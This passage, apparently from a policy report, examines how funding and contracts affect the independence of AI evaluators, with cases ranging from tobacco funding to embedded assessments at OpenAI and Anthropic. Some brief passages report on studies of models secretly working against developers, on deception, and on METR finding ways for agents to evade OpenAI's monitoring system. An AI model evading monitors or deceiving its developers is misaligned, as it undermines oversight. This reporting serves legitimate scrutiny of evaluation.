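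The trust's investments have also caused embarrassment. In 2015 the Guardian urged large charities to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies while its own fund still held such investments, which it then promised to sell.

### Philip Morris's twelve-year pledge

In September 2017 the cigarette maker Philip Morris International promised a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World about $80 million a year for twelve years, or $960 million in all, to pay for research on ending smoking. The foundation described itself as free from any third party's control or influence. The table shows amounts in millions of dollars, taken from the agreements and tax returns that Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* summarises.

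| Year | Original pledge | Pledge as revised in 2020 | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 80 | – | 80 |
| 2019 | 80 | – | 80 |
| 2020 | 80 | 45 | 45 |
| 2021 | 80 | 45 | 40 |
| 2022 | 80 | 35 | 17.5 |
| 2023 | 80 | 35 | 17.5, plus a final grant of 122.5 |
| 2024–2029 | 480 | 210 | None |

At the end of 2019, Philip Morris still owed the foundation $800 million under its original pledge. A revision in September 2020 cut this to $370 million, of which the foundation eventually received $242.5 million. The company could have afforded the rest, since the original pledge of $80 million a year was only about 1 percent of its yearly profit.

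The revised agreement also described the foundation as "free from improper influence" instead of "free from influence", and stated that it could exchange information with Philip Morris. The foundation had no other donor, so it was in a poor position to refuse these changes, though this does not prove that the company traded money for the new wording.

The original agreement had already narrowed the research. Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023) point out in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* that the agreement made the money conditional on work about "tobacco harm reduction", which mostly means moving smokers to products such as e-cigarettes and heated tobacco, which Philip Morris sells. Taxes and advertising bans, which would reduce the company's sales, fell outside the agreed subject.

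Legg and colleagues collected more than 700 documents and other items over four years and compared the foundation's conduct with a list of methods that companies have used to influence science. They found close similarities, such as research that presented the industry's products as the solution. They had no comparison group of independently funded harm-reduction researchers, some of whom might have reached the same conclusions. They work at the University of Bath, whose researchers run Tobacco Tactics and have long criticised the industry, but the wording of the agreements and the sums in the tax returns do not depend on their opinion.

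Within weeks of the announcement, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2017) refused to work with the foundation and urged governments to do the same. It cited a treaty that obliges its members to protect health policy from the tobacco industry. It also noted that Philip Morris had just spent about $24 million on a failed legal challenge to Uruguay's graphic health warnings. The deans of 17 American and Canadian schools of public health refused to collaborate in January 2018, according to *Heated tobacco products*. BRAC, a large charity in Bangladesh, returned its grant.

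*The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* attributes this rejection entirely to how the foundation got its money, not to the positions it took. If that is right, even sound research from the foundation would have had trouble finding readers.

Philip Morris and the foundation ended the pledge in autumn 2023. The final payment of $122.5 million equaled seven more years at $17.5 million a year, so it replaced the rest of a pledge that could have been broken with a small endowment. A new president, Cliff Douglas, took over at the same time. Vaping Post's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Unveils New Name, Logo and Website* (2024) reports that he often recalled making the company "throw the money over the wall, turn around, and walk away".

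The foundation became Global Action to End Smoking in 2024 and is now funded mainly by this money. Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking* reports that the organization's assets fell from $129.3 million to $115.4 million during 2025. At that rate, they would last about eight more years. The organization says it does not accept money from tobacco companies, although its bylaws would allow it to. The WHO still refused to work with it in June 2024.

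The lump sum removed Philip Morris's power to stop paying, but it came after six years in which the company had chosen the subject and renegotiated the terms. If Philip Morris had paid the same money in full in 2017, with no conditions on the research, to trustees it had not picked, the funding would have been much harder to criticise. The WHO might have refused it anyway, because it objected to tobacco money of any kind.

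No treaty keeps governments away from AI labs, so an evaluator endowed by labs would probably avoid such a boycott, but it could still face the same distrust. To reduce that distrust, a lab that founds an endowment could invite a public agency or an insurer to contribute and to help choose the trustees, much as a regulator shared the cost of the Health Effects Institute. Multi-year promises, including Anthropic's five-year commitment to pay Accenture, need the same scrutiny as the Philip Morris pledge, because their value depends on what the contract allows the payer to change.

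### A proposed endowment for research on AI governance

In a March 2026 paper, Wallsten proposes that the leading labs endow an institute with $250 million. The institute would employ fourteen resident scholars and cost about $12 million a year. The labs' gift would be irrevocable, and donors would have no board seats or veto. Trustees would serve staggered terms, and the institute would publish its conflict-of-interest rules.

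Wallsten's assumed payout of 5 percent is slightly optimistic. It yields $12.5 million a year from a $250 million endowment, but a 4 percent payout yields only $10 million. At that rate, covering the detailed budget of $11.6 million would require a $290 million endowment. Wallsten also recommends adding income from foundations and research grants, and notes that the Santa Fe Institute, the model for the proposal, ran operating deficits in 2022 and 2023 despite having been well regarded for four decades.

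The labs would be acting partly out of self-interest. Wallsten argues that they would all suffer if a preventable failure led to excessive regulation or a loss of public confidence, and that no lab can produce credible independent research alone. But as with most public goods, each lab would still prefer the others to pay.

Wallsten's institute would study questions such as whether labs' safety rules restrain them. It would use public information rather than evaluate models, so that it never needed a lab's goodwill. An endowed evaluator would still need a lab's permission to test the lab's next model.

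Funding also does not protect a research group from the institution that houses it. Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, in April 2024. Wallsten writes that it had not lost its funding. The faculty that housed it had frozen its fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew staff contracts. Wallsten therefore wants the new institute to be a standalone organization with its own board.

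### Keeping the trustees honest

Once the founder has given up control of the money, the trustees become the main target for anyone who wants to influence the evaluator. A founder who appoints the first board may not need any later influence. On a board of nine where three trustees leave every two years, the founder's choices lose their majority after four years if universities, consumer groups and professional societies fill the vacancies. If the board fills its own vacancies, as the Scott Trust does, the founder's outlook can last for generations. In both cases, staggered terms prevent anyone from replacing the whole board at once.

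Outside bodies that appoint trustees also have standing to object when the trustees do poor work. Courts and charity regulators generally step in when trustees misuse money, but much less often when they show bad judgement. The appointing bodies could be allowed to remove a trustee for neglect, if a large majority agrees and the reasons are published. They should not be able to remove one over an evaluation's findings, because that would transfer the founder's power of dismissal to them.

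An endowment's capital can create a conflict of interest. Some of the philanthropic wealth that might endow an evaluator is in Anthropic shares. If a donor gave $500 million in a lab's shares and the evaluator kept them, a critical report that lowered the price by 5 percent would cost it $25 million, more than a year's budget. The remedy is a rule that requires the trustees to sell the shares by a fixed date and gives them no choice about timing. Ordinary index funds also hold Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, so the investment policy would have to exclude labs and their largest backers by name.

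Rules on the trustees' own investments need equal care, and a sensible limit would be a dollar amount or zero, rather than a percentage. Global Action to End Smoking requires people to disclose stakes of 5 percent or more in tobacco and nicotine companies, but Tobacco Tactics points out that even 1 percent of a large tobacco company could be worth over a billion dollars. In an AI lab worth $500 billion, a 0.01 percent stake would be worth $50 million.

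An evaluator with secure funding can also grow idle, or keep busy with easy work. Wallsten worries most about research bodies that drift towards whatever they can measure, and suggests that the founders redesign or abandon the institute if it has not informed a single policy or company decision after five years. The reviewers should have no stake in its survival or in being hired for the next review. The five-year test needs some adjustment for an AI evaluator, because a lab could make the evaluator fail by ignoring every report. Reviewers could instead repeat some of its evaluations and check whether it had tested the dangers it said it would.

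Any review that can close an evaluator brings back some of the threat that the endowment removed. A partial endowment is a milder way to keep an evaluator accountable. A $250 million endowment could cover $10 million of an evaluator's $20 million annual budget, with the rest coming from a pooled fund and several donors. If the evaluator became lazy, these funders would leave and it would shrink by half. But angering a donor who gave $2 million would cost it only a tenth of its budget, so it could still afford to publish.

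## Government funding: case histories

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most powerful AI models before release, costs about £60 million a year. Few donors could endow an evaluator of that size. A government can pay for one out of taxes and pass laws that require labs to open their systems to evaluators. But ministers and legislators may want good news about their national companies, and the next government may want a different kind of evaluator or none at all.

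### Public budgets in 2026

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, so its staff are civil servants who answer to a minister. The department's published plans gave AISI £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the following four years, a cut of 9 percent before inflation. In October 2026, however, the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If AISI spends this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year. The promise followed months of growing concern about security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

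AISI does much of its testing itself but also pays outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme with grants of up to £200,000, enough for 25 grants at the maximum. The programme covers areas critical to national security, so the government had narrowed the subject before any researcher applied.

The American equivalent, which has had three names since 2023, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Its budget of $10 million is about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A House committee has unanimously backed a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte,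 called even that insufficient. He proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. The bill would only permit the spending, so Congress would still have to approve the money every year.

The European Commission relies more on contractors. Its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, invited bids in 2025 for about €9 million of technical help. It split the work into six lots covering dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, so that specialists could bid for the part they knew best.

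| Body | Public money | What labs provide |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year, plus £120 million promised in October 2026 | Voluntary early access to models, and contributions to one research fund |
| US centre at NIST | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | Voluntary early access to models |
| EU AI Office | About €9 million in contracts for outside help | Information and access that the AI Act lets it demand |

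In Britain, the labs contribute money as well as access. AISI runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. Amazon's cloud business has contributed to the fund, and OpenAI has given £5.6 million. OpenAI's money pays for outside research, not for AISI's tests of its models, but it still gives AISI a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

AISI has also hired from the labs. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to work at OpenAI and was the prime minister's AI adviser in early 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*. The interim director at the time had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. They bring rare expertise, but they also tie the institute's leadership to the industry, the prime minister's office and the intelligence services.

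### When the state has a favourite

The American centre's remit openly includes helping American companies. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Commerce Department told the centre to guard against foreign regulation that burdened American technology. A month later, in its AI plan, the White House asked the centre to examine Chinese models for signs of Communist Party propaganda and censorship.

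That September the centre published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. It found that they lagged behind American models and that attackers could more easily hijack agents built on them. The findings may well be right, and other evaluators could repeat the tests because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. But readers have reason to wonder what the centre would have published if the American models had done worse. An evaluator can mislead readers through its choice of what to test and publish, as newspapers did when they gave less coverage to their advertisers' safety recalls.

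A government can also be hostile to one of its own companies. In April 2026 the centre's new director, Collin Burns, left after less than a week. According to Syzov (2026), who summarised the American coverage for a Ukrainian news site, the Washington Post's sources said officials had pushed Burns out over his past work at Anthropic, with which the administration was in conflict. In June the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, citing national security. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, reported that the company would disable both models for all customers. The government lifted the controls by the end of the month, after the commerce secretary said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans.

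The centre does not seem to have played a central part in the export decision, but it belongs to the department that made the decision. A director who has just seen a predecessor removed for having worked at Anthropic would need some courage to publish a report that cleared the company. An evaluator in that position could be biased against one lab and in favour of the rest.

The British government has a milder conflict of interest. The Treasury's October announcement also included £60 million to invest in British AI companies and a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic promised the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, while the government is spending £100 million on it. None of these credits go to AISI, but the government, which sets AISI's budget, now has a reason to stay on good terms with two of the companies AISI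 tests. There is no public evidence that this has softened any of AISI's reports.

### New governments and new missions

A Conservative government set up AISI in 2023 as a task force with £100 million. It survived Labour's election victory in July 2024, but in February 2025 Labour renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security. Ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Researchers who thought discrimination was the most serious harm from AI lost a possible funder, although AISI's budget was secure.

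The American centre has changed more, and faster. Its first director left within weeks of Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the centre's new name as part of a wider effort to loosen federal oversight, which moved the centre's emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. He was still doing both jobs in November.

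In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August, members of Congress began asking why. Some findings may be too dangerous to publish, such as a working method for attacking a power grid. But halting all such reports also hides results that would merely embarrass someone, and outsiders cannot tell how many of those there are.

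By November the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since an official who takes an interest in an evaluator's budget may also care what it concludes.

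Outsiders have struggled to learn how the government's testing works. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the administration's voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement in September. The White House's cyber office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

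None of these changes required a cut in funding. A donor who wants an evaluator to change direction usually has to persuade its managers or stop giving. A minister, by contrast, can rename a directorate, replace its head and forbid it to publish without changing its budget. As with the PCAOB, which inspects American audit firms, control over appointments may matter more than control over money, and so may control over publication.

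### Public broadcasting at two distances

Public broadcasters have faced the same problem for a century because they report on the politicians who decide their funding. Countries have tried very different ways to stop politicians from using that funding to influence coverage.

The BBC gets most of its money from a licence fee that households must pay if they watch live television or use its streaming service. The fee has been £180 a year since April 2026 and brings in almost £4 billion a year in total. The current royal charter, which runs from 2017 to the end of 2027, sets out the BBC's purpose and guarantees its independence. The government appoints the chair and four other members of a board of up to fourteen, and the BBC fills the remaining seats.

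This arrangement has survived serious disputes with the government. In 2003 the BBC reported that Tony Blair's government had exaggerated the evidence about Iraq's weapons. A judge's inquiry criticised the BBC's report in 2004, and its chair and director-general both resigned. Viewers kept paying the fee, and the government renewed the BBC's charter for another ten years from 2007.

But ministers still set the fee. In 2015 they persuaded the BBC to take on the cost of free licences for people over 75, which the government had been paying. In 2022 they froze the fee at £159 for two years, citing household bills. Between April 2021 and April 2024, prices rose by about 21 percent and the fee by less than 7 percent, so the income from each licence bought roughly 12 percent less. The BBC has never had to fear losing all its funding in a single year, but it has had to negotiate that funding with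 politicians its journalists were covering.

The United States Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) in 1967 to pass federal money to public radio and television stations and to try to protect them from political pressure. The president chose its board with the Senate's consent, and no more than a bare majority could come from one party. A statutory formula divided the money, most of which went to local stations. After President Nixon vetoed the CPB's funding in 1972, Congress began to approve the money two years ahead so that no politician could punish a programme with an immediate cut.

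In May 2025 President Trump accused the national networks NPR and PBS of bias and ordered the CPB to stop funding them. He also asked Congress to take back about $1.1 billion it had already approved for the CPB for the next two years. The Senate can pass such requests by a simple majority, without the 60 votes that most bills need in practice. The Senate voted 51 to 48 in favour, Trump signed the bill in July, and the CPB's board voted in January 2026 to dissolve the corporation.

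Congress approved the CPB's money in advance, which had protected it from a president acting alone but not from one whose party also controlled both houses. How much each broadcaster suffered depended on its other income. NPR received only about 1 percent of its revenue directly from the federal government. Some rural stations had depended on the CPB for more than half of theirs, though they had little to do with the programmes that had angered the president.

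| | BBC | CPB before 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | A compulsory fee on households | General taxation |
| Who set the amount | Ministers, usually for several years | Congress, two years ahead |
| How politicians could end it | By changing the law on the fee or not renewing the charter | By a simple majority in both houses and the president's signature |
| Usual form of pressure | A freeze or a new cost at the next settlement | A threat to cut or abolish the funding |

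Comparative research on public media mostly supports multi-year funding and legal protection. *Public Media and Political Independence* (Benson and Powers, 2011), written for Free Press, an American group that campaigns for public media, examined fourteen democracies and recommended multi-year funding and boards at arm's length from ministers. *Explaining the De Facto Independence of Public Broadcasters* (Hanretty, 2010) found that broadcasters with stronger legal protection were more independent in practice. It measured independence partly by whether chief executives lost their jobs after a change of government, and the American AI centre has not done well by that measure.

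Neff and Pickard (2021) compared 33 countries in *Funding Democracy* and found that secure, generous funding for public media went together with healthier democracy. They could not show which caused which. Governments that respect criticism may be the ones that write good funding laws, in which case copying the law would help less than the correlation suggests. The US Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) had many of the recommended safeguards on paper.

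### Four ways to pay with public money

A government can fund AI evaluations by running its own institute on a yearly appropriation, giving a private evaluator a multi-year grant, buying particular tests through a competitive contract, or letting a research council distribute grants on the advice of other researchers.

| Instrument | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sets the amount | Who can stop the money |
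|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | The legislature or a minister | The legislature, every year | The legislature, by voting nothing or taking money back |
| Multi-year grant | The agency | The agency, when it makes the award | The agency, if the terms allow it to cancel early |
| Competitive contract | Agency officials, using published criteria | The winning bid, below a ceiling | The agency, when the contract ends or under its cancellation clause |
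| Peer-reviewed grant | A panel of researchers | The council, within a total the government sets | The council, or the government through the council |

Yearly appropriations give hostile politicians the most opportunities to end an evaluator's funding. Suppose each budget vote has a 10 percent chance of ending it. An evaluator that needs a new vote every year has a 66 percent chance of keeping its funding for four years (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), while one that receives four years of funding in a single vote has a 90 percent chance, provided nobody can cancel the award.

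Congress also votes late. Fiscal year 2026 began on 1 October 2025, but Trump did not sign the law that funds the Commerce Department until 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The government shut down for 43 days in between. Labs can release more than one model in that time.

The security of a multi-year grant depends on its cancellation terms. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation cancelled more than 1,000 peer-reviewed research grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation, saying they no longer matched its priorities. In August that year President Trump ordered federal agencies to have political appointees review new grants, and to add terms that let the government end a grant when its priorities change. An American evaluator with a four-year grant on those terms can't count on four years of funding.

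Contracts suit work that the buyer can define in advance, such as a test of whether a model helps people to make a pathogen. Published criteria make it harder for officials to pick a friend, and a losing bidder can complain. But the buyer writes the specification, so an evaluator that discovers an unexpected danger halfway through may have no budget to investigate it. The evaluator may also hesitate to offend an agency whose next contract it hopes to win. The state is the client in this client-pays arrangement but, unlike a lab, it is not paying to have its own product checked.

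Research councils put the most people between a politician and an evaluator. Under British law, ministers must respect the principle that researchers are the best judges of individual proposals, though ministers still control the total budget and the broad priorities. DSIT gave UKRI, the councils' parent body, £38.6 billion for the four years from 2026, according to *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*. AISI's planned £240 million over the same period equals about 0.6 percent of that, so the councils could support a good deal of evaluation research without a new appropriation. American researchers have less room because federal research funding is due to fall in 2027, according to Kovac (2026) in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

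Peer review is slow, though. A panel that takes six months to judge a proposal cannot commission a test of a model that a lab plans to release next month. But it could pay for better testing methods, which other evaluators would use. The field is small, so the reviewers would also need rules on conflicts of interest.

### Powers, pay and politics

The best argument for public money is that it can come with legal power. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, appoint independent experts to do the work, and fine a company that refuses. A private evaluator working under that law doesn't need the company's goodwill. A government can also let its testers see secret intelligence about weapons or foreign hackers, which no foundation can provide.

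Public funding does not automatically give an evaluator the legal power to access models. AISI and the American centre both depend on voluntary access, like most private evaluators. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US government early access to unreleased models, but they could presumably withdraw it. In September Trump asked the labs for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, without saying how the government would check compliance. To get the full benefit of a public evaluator, a legislature has to fund it and also require access by law.

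Supporters also argue that a public evaluator has no commercial client, so it does not lose a fee if it offends a lab, and it can test labs that would never have hired it. This seems right, but when the industry lobbies for an evaluator's budget, the evaluator has some reason to keep the industry's support. OpenAI, for example, has urged policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. This does not prove that the centre is lenient, since a lab may want a credible tester or prefer one federal body to fifty state regulators.

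Pay is a serious weakness of government institutes. AISI has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for a civil servant but a fraction of what the leading labs offer. The American bill would limit how many specially recruited technical experts the centre could hire, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove the limit. An institute that cannot keep experienced staff will depend on people who will soon join a lab, or on contractors who also work for one. Governments could reduce the problem by funding private evaluation organisations, which can set their own salaries.

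Political control is harder to prevent, but a law could limit it by giving the head of a public evaluator a fixed term that outlasts one government. It could let ministers dismiss that person only for misconduct or neglect. It could also require the evaluator to publish every report by a deadline, with a narrow exception for dangerous details and an independent judge to decide what falls within it. The House bill would make the American centre harder to abolish by putting it into law, but a statute, like a minister's order, can omit any requirement to publish.

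Several governments could also share the cost of an evaluator. Britain has less reason than the United States to protect an American lab's reputation. If Britain, the EU and Canada each paid a third, no single election could end all the funding. The governments would need different interests for this to work, as would the contributors to a private fund. If all three were competing to host a lab's next data centre, they might all prefer a mild report on that lab.

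## AI evaluators paid by the labs: the record of disclosures and the proposed laws

Government institutes test only some of the most advanced AI models, and the labs do most of the reported testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, covers 75 public system cards, the reports that labs publish alongside new models. The cards cite 519 evaluations, of which 68 percent were the labs' own. Outsiders did the other 166 or so, roughly two per card.

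The study traces each evaluation to the organisation behind it and then to that organisation's funders. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several labs' cards, and some had received money from a lab whose models they helped evaluate. The funding came mainly from a small group of philanthropists, companies and governments.

The study found that funding was significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce. Some concentration would occur by luck, and the usual way to account for this is to assign the funding links at random many times and see how often the result is as concentrated as the real one. For example, if 20 funders made 40 grants, and each grant was equally likely to come from any of them, the average funder would make two grants, and a funder with ten or more would appear in fewer than one in a thousand random assignments.

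Beating chance is a fairly low bar, because funders have unequal budgets. A foundation with a hundred times as much money as another will make more grants even if nobody is trying to steer the field. A map of funders also can't show whether evaluators paid by labs reach milder conclusions than other evaluators.

The study covers only the links that evaluators and funders disclose. An evaluator may keep a fee confidential, and free computing or shares may not appear in any list of grants. The system cards are also selective, since the labs write them and can leave out an outside test if they disliked the result. These gaps are probably not random, because payers have the most reason to hide the most awkward links.

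Some links between AI companies and evaluators are public but indirect. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped grants, investors' stakes and people's previous jobs. The map shows billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to compile the map, calls it incomplete and asks readers to report errors.

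### OpenAI and FrontierMath

When the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not disclose OpenAI's support for the project. FrontierMath tests AI models on original mathematics problems that can take experts hours or days to solve, and the best models at the time solved under 2 percent. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent. Epoch AI updated its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

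In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and could see most of the solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known this. Epoch AI's leaders apologised and said their contract had barred them from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. They said they should have bargained harder for the right to tell the mathematicians.

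OpenAI had promised, though only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. As a check, Epoch AI planned to withhold the solutions to 50 of them. A set that small can reveal only heavy cheating, because a model that can really solve 25 percent of such problems will score at least six percentage points too high or too low about a third of the time.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, which scored about 10 percent. This doesn't prove that the score reported in December was false, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power and on a smaller set of problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. But people who read about the December score had no easy way of knowing that the company had paid for the test and had seen most of the answers.

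A funder that can require secrecy in a contract controls when readers learn of its role. Evaluators can guard against this by publishing a disclosure rule before they negotiate, so that labs know they cannot pay to keep their funding secret. Epoch AI now commits to disclosing all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. To avoid subsidising companies, it aims to charge them at least as much as industry consultants do, and it puts any profit back into its work. It also holds some semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio, which gives it a modest interest in the industry's success.

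### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic announced the largest sum yet for outside evaluation on 18 September 2026. According to its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, and its staff will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended and test the safeguards.

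Anthropic pays Accenture directly because the pooled or government funding it would prefer did not exist yet, as Stanciuc reported. But it could have put its own money into a trust without waiting for other labs and let outside trustees choose the evaluators, much as Meta did for its Oversight Board. A fifth of $1 billion is $200 million a year, not far below what Koivula and Tlaie's proposed levy would raise from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together.

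Accenture also has much other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large organisations adopt Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic said then that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude and that tens of thousands of Accenture developers would get Claude Code, its programming tool. By September, Accenture was the largest user of Claude Code. A report that discouraged companies from using Claude would therefore hurt Accenture's consulting sales.

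On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is an association of evaluators, so some of the signatories compete with Accenture for this work. Under the letter's terms, labs may pay evaluators if the payment does not depend on the findings and the funding is secure even after an unflattering report. But evaluators may have no other significant commercial business with the lab, a condition that Accenture does not meet.

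There is still a case for Accenture. It knows how ordinary companies use AI, which a small research group may not. With revenue of about $70 billion a year, it could also afford to lose Anthropic as a client. By DeAngelo's reasoning, a firm of that size should be hard to pressure because a scandal would cost it so much business with other clients.

The condition from the economic models gives a rough estimate of when Accenture would gain from softening a report. Suppose exposure as a lenient evaluator would cost Accenture 1 percent of a year's revenue, or $700 million, and has a 10 percent chance. The expected loss is $70 million. If a critical report raises the chance of losing Anthropic's business by 40 percentage points, softening the report is profitable only when that business is worth more than $175 million to Accenture. An evaluation contract alone might not be worth that much, but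 the contract and the sales partnership together could be.

Spending $1 billion of its own money makes Accenture more dependent on the labs, because a firm that spends heavily on skills only a few labs want can recover the money only if those labs keep hiring it. Faculty's managers may have far more at stake than Accenture as a whole, just as Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron much more than the worldwide firm did.

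### Who decides what the public reads

Paid evaluators also seem to have weaker rights to publish. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI were still pressing for strict control over publication in early October. Two people who knew about the talks told Reuters that the labs feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that new firms need its approval until they know its models better.

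METR, which takes no money from labs, belongs to the first group. Syzov (2026) reports for a Ukrainian news site that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, confidential legal advice and the design of its models, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Accenture, which Anthropic pays, is presumably one of the new firms. If so, it needs Anthropic's approval to publish, unlike METR.

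A right to approve a report gives a lab more control than a right to redact it. Readers can see that a number has been redacted and ask why, but a lab that withholds approval can delay the whole report until its model has been on sale for months, without giving a reason. Anthropic's explanation, that new evaluators may misunderstand its models, is reasonable for a first report, but it would be more convincing if the right of approval had an expiry date.

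OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports and usually only removed secret details.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) gathered most of the agreements' terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
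| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two public reports from six staff over four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
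| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | One public report after a six-week pilot |

OpenAI offers to pay its assessors, but METR and Transluce decline. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither the organisation nor its staff will accept payment, though OpenAI will provide computing, devices and a place to work. Apollo Research and Goodfire, by contrast, have products that AI developers might buy. Apollo offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, and Goodfire will use its own software platform for the assessment.

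Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, and that is probably the best way to judge it. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience and will use the findings to fix problems, so the company has good reason to want them to be accurate, as drug companies do with their animal studies. But such work should not count as independent evidence that OpenAI's models are safe.

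All the assessors face limits on what they can publish. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. It may remove evidence behind Apollo Research's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits in public an essential part of the agreement.

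The rule on conversations gives OpenAI more control. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that the company skipped a safety test, Apollo has to find a record of the omission or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo still has more access to employees than some of the others, since Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all.

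Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. It can send an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on a finding that the public never sees. OpenAI must also approve each staff member Transluce sends. Screening for security and conflicts of interest is sensible, but it gives the company some say over who checks it.

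Transluce's best safeguard is its promise to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI slightly more reason to grant access, and lets readers see which dangers may have gone untested.

A lab can still drop an evaluator that refuses its fees. Transluce and OpenAI plan to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. That access is valuable to a research organisation, and OpenAI can still withhold it if the first report is embarrassing.

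Unpaid evaluators do publish unwelcome findings. In October 2026, METR reported on a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. OpenAI has since extended the system, and it has tentatively agreed to another such test by METR.

### Anthropic's stake in Goodfire

Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI is also awkward because OpenAI's rival Anthropic owns shares in Goodfire. Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, reportedly investing $1 million. Menlo Ventures, which led the round, also has a large investment in Anthropic.

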